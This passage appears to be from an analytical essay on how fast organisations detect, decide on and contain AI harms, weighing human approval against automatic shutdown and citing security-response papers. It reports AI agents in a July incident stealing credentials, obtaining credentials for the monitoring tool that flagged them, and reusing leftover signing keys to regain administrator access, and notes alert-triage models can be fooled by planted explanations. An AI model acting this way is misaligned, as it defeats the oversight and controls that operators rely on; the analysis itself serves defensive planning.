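| 36 hours | 9 days | 3 days | 256 |
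| 18 hours | 4.5 days | 3 days | 1,024 |
| 9 hours | 2.25 days | 3 days | 16,384 |

Detection takes longer than all the other stages combined until the third halving of the harm's doubling time, when it starts to take less. A company that concluded from slow harms that detection was its weak point would be spending money on the wrong stage once a harm doubled every nine hours.

The July attack didn't double steadily, so the equivalent test is to suppose the agents had worked twice as fast. If an alert had come at the first theft, OpenAI would have had nearly six hours to spare before the first command on a Hugging Face server. With agents twice as fast, it would have had ten minutes to spare. If the agents had been modestly faster still, tracing and deciding would have taken too long, however good the monitor was.

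### The claim that human approval dominates

Cadet and colleagues, who built a language-model system to analyse security logs, write that human decisions and approval workflows "typically dominate total incident response time". They conclude that their system's speed makes detection a small part of that time. They cite no source for the claim about human decisions and approvals and didn't measure it, reporting times only for their own software.

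Other papers have the same gap. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system that recommends responses to attacks, takes a median of 6.33 seconds after the first warning sign to show an analyst a recommendation with an explanation, and spends 60% of that time writing the explanation. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) reports a mean of about 33 seconds over 30 runs, most of it spent waiting for the language model. Both measurements cover only the software, not the analyst's decision. If analysis takes seconds, almost any human step will take longer, so the claim is believable for the interval between an alert and a response. These papers can't show how much longer, or whether approval takes more time than repair.

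Five dated cases allow a rough comparison of the stages after detection. The decision took longest in two of them, Grok and, if the June alert counts, OpenAI. It was not the longest stage for GPT-4o, where the decision took hours and the rollback a day, or for Anthropic's tests or Hugging Face. If time is counted from the onset of the harm, the decision took longest in even fewer cases.

Neither of the two slow decisions seems to have been held up by an approval process. OpenAI's on-call staff made the wrong decision, and xAI left the feature running even though it had the facts from the start. Faster approval would have led to the same decisions sooner.

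Cadet and colleagues also argue that the speed of analysis should be compared with the speed of the response, not the speed of the attack. That comparison is a poor guide when the attack is quick. In their own test, the core of the attack took 60 seconds and their system examined the logs in five-minute windows, so the attack could be over before the window closed. A slow human response would then be a reason to contain the attacker automatically rather than accept the detector's delay.

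### The argument over automatic shutdown

If people take too long to decide, a company can decide in advance when to pause a system and let software do it. The case for this is clearest when the harm must be stopped sooner than a person can be reached. OpenAI's present targets allow up to an hour between the monitor's finding and a pause. If a harm becomes intolerable after ten doublings and doubles every six minutes, it will reach that point in an hour, too soon for any on-call rota to stop it.

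The best evidence on the benefits of automation comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which simulates a large company's computer network with 26 types of attack. Human review contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks. About two of its 16 actions a day affected harmless activity.

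The two medians cover different sets of attacks, and the software may have handled the clearer ones. If the medians are comparable, automation saved about 20 minutes. That would reduce the final damage by 4% for a harm that doubles every six hours, and by three-quarters for one that doubles every ten minutes. Few AI harms documented so far have doubled every ten minutes, though harm from an agent that can copy itself or hijack accounts unaided might.

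The two needless actions a day would matter little in a laboratory that can restart a test, but in a product that hospitals or banks depend on, they could do more harm than the attacks. The proportion of false stops would also probably be higher outside the simulation, because real attacks are rarer. Canale says the simulated network had ideal records and calls its positive results best cases. On one set of real login records, his systems found the planted attackers only once while staying within their limit on false alarms. The complete system found 17% of attacks whose types he had kept out of the tuning, compared with 57% to 61% of familiar ones. An AI company most needs to stop new kinds of agent behaviour, and a switch that depends on recognising them will often not be used.

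In Canale's other results, a language model that sorted alerts removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks. Attackers could raise that share by planting innocent explanations in the records. When a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and limited what the model could close, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated networks, and four attacks in three new networks. Letting software stop agents is safer than letting it clear them, because someone can restart an agent that was wrongly stopped, while the harm from one that was wrongly cleared continues with nobody looking.

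This single-author preprint is about attacks on company networks, so its numbers won't carry over directly to AI agents. OpenAI has reported more closely related evidence from its coding product, which has a mode where a second model reviews any action that needs special permission before the agent takes it. In preliminary experiments, that reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran these experiments on an incident it already understood and gives no figure for how often the reviewer would block legitimate work. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, which would shorten remediation even if people still gave the order.

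There are three further arguments against automatic shutdown:

- It gives attackers a weapon, since anyone who can trigger the alarm can take the service down.
- A capable agent may disable the switch. On 19 July the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert against them.
- Stopping an agent leaves its work in place. On the same day, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

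A failure of the package store interrupted OpenAI's tests from 4 to 7 July, as an automatic shutdown switch would have done. This gained only about three days, because OpenAI restarted the tests before the leaders of its response understood what the agents had been doing. With an automatic switch, people decide when to restart instead of when to stop. That is an improvement only if someone has to explain the alarm before restarting.

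How much software should decide alone depends on how much damage a wrong decision could do. Software can pause a single agent, account or internal test without human approval if it preserves the logs, but a person should approve the restart. People should decide whether to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on, unless the harm could spread faster than they can respond. Even a fully automatic response takes time. When Xiao and colleagues let agents handle their own incidents, checking for a problem took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while containing and repairing the damage typically took about as long as the agent's own work.
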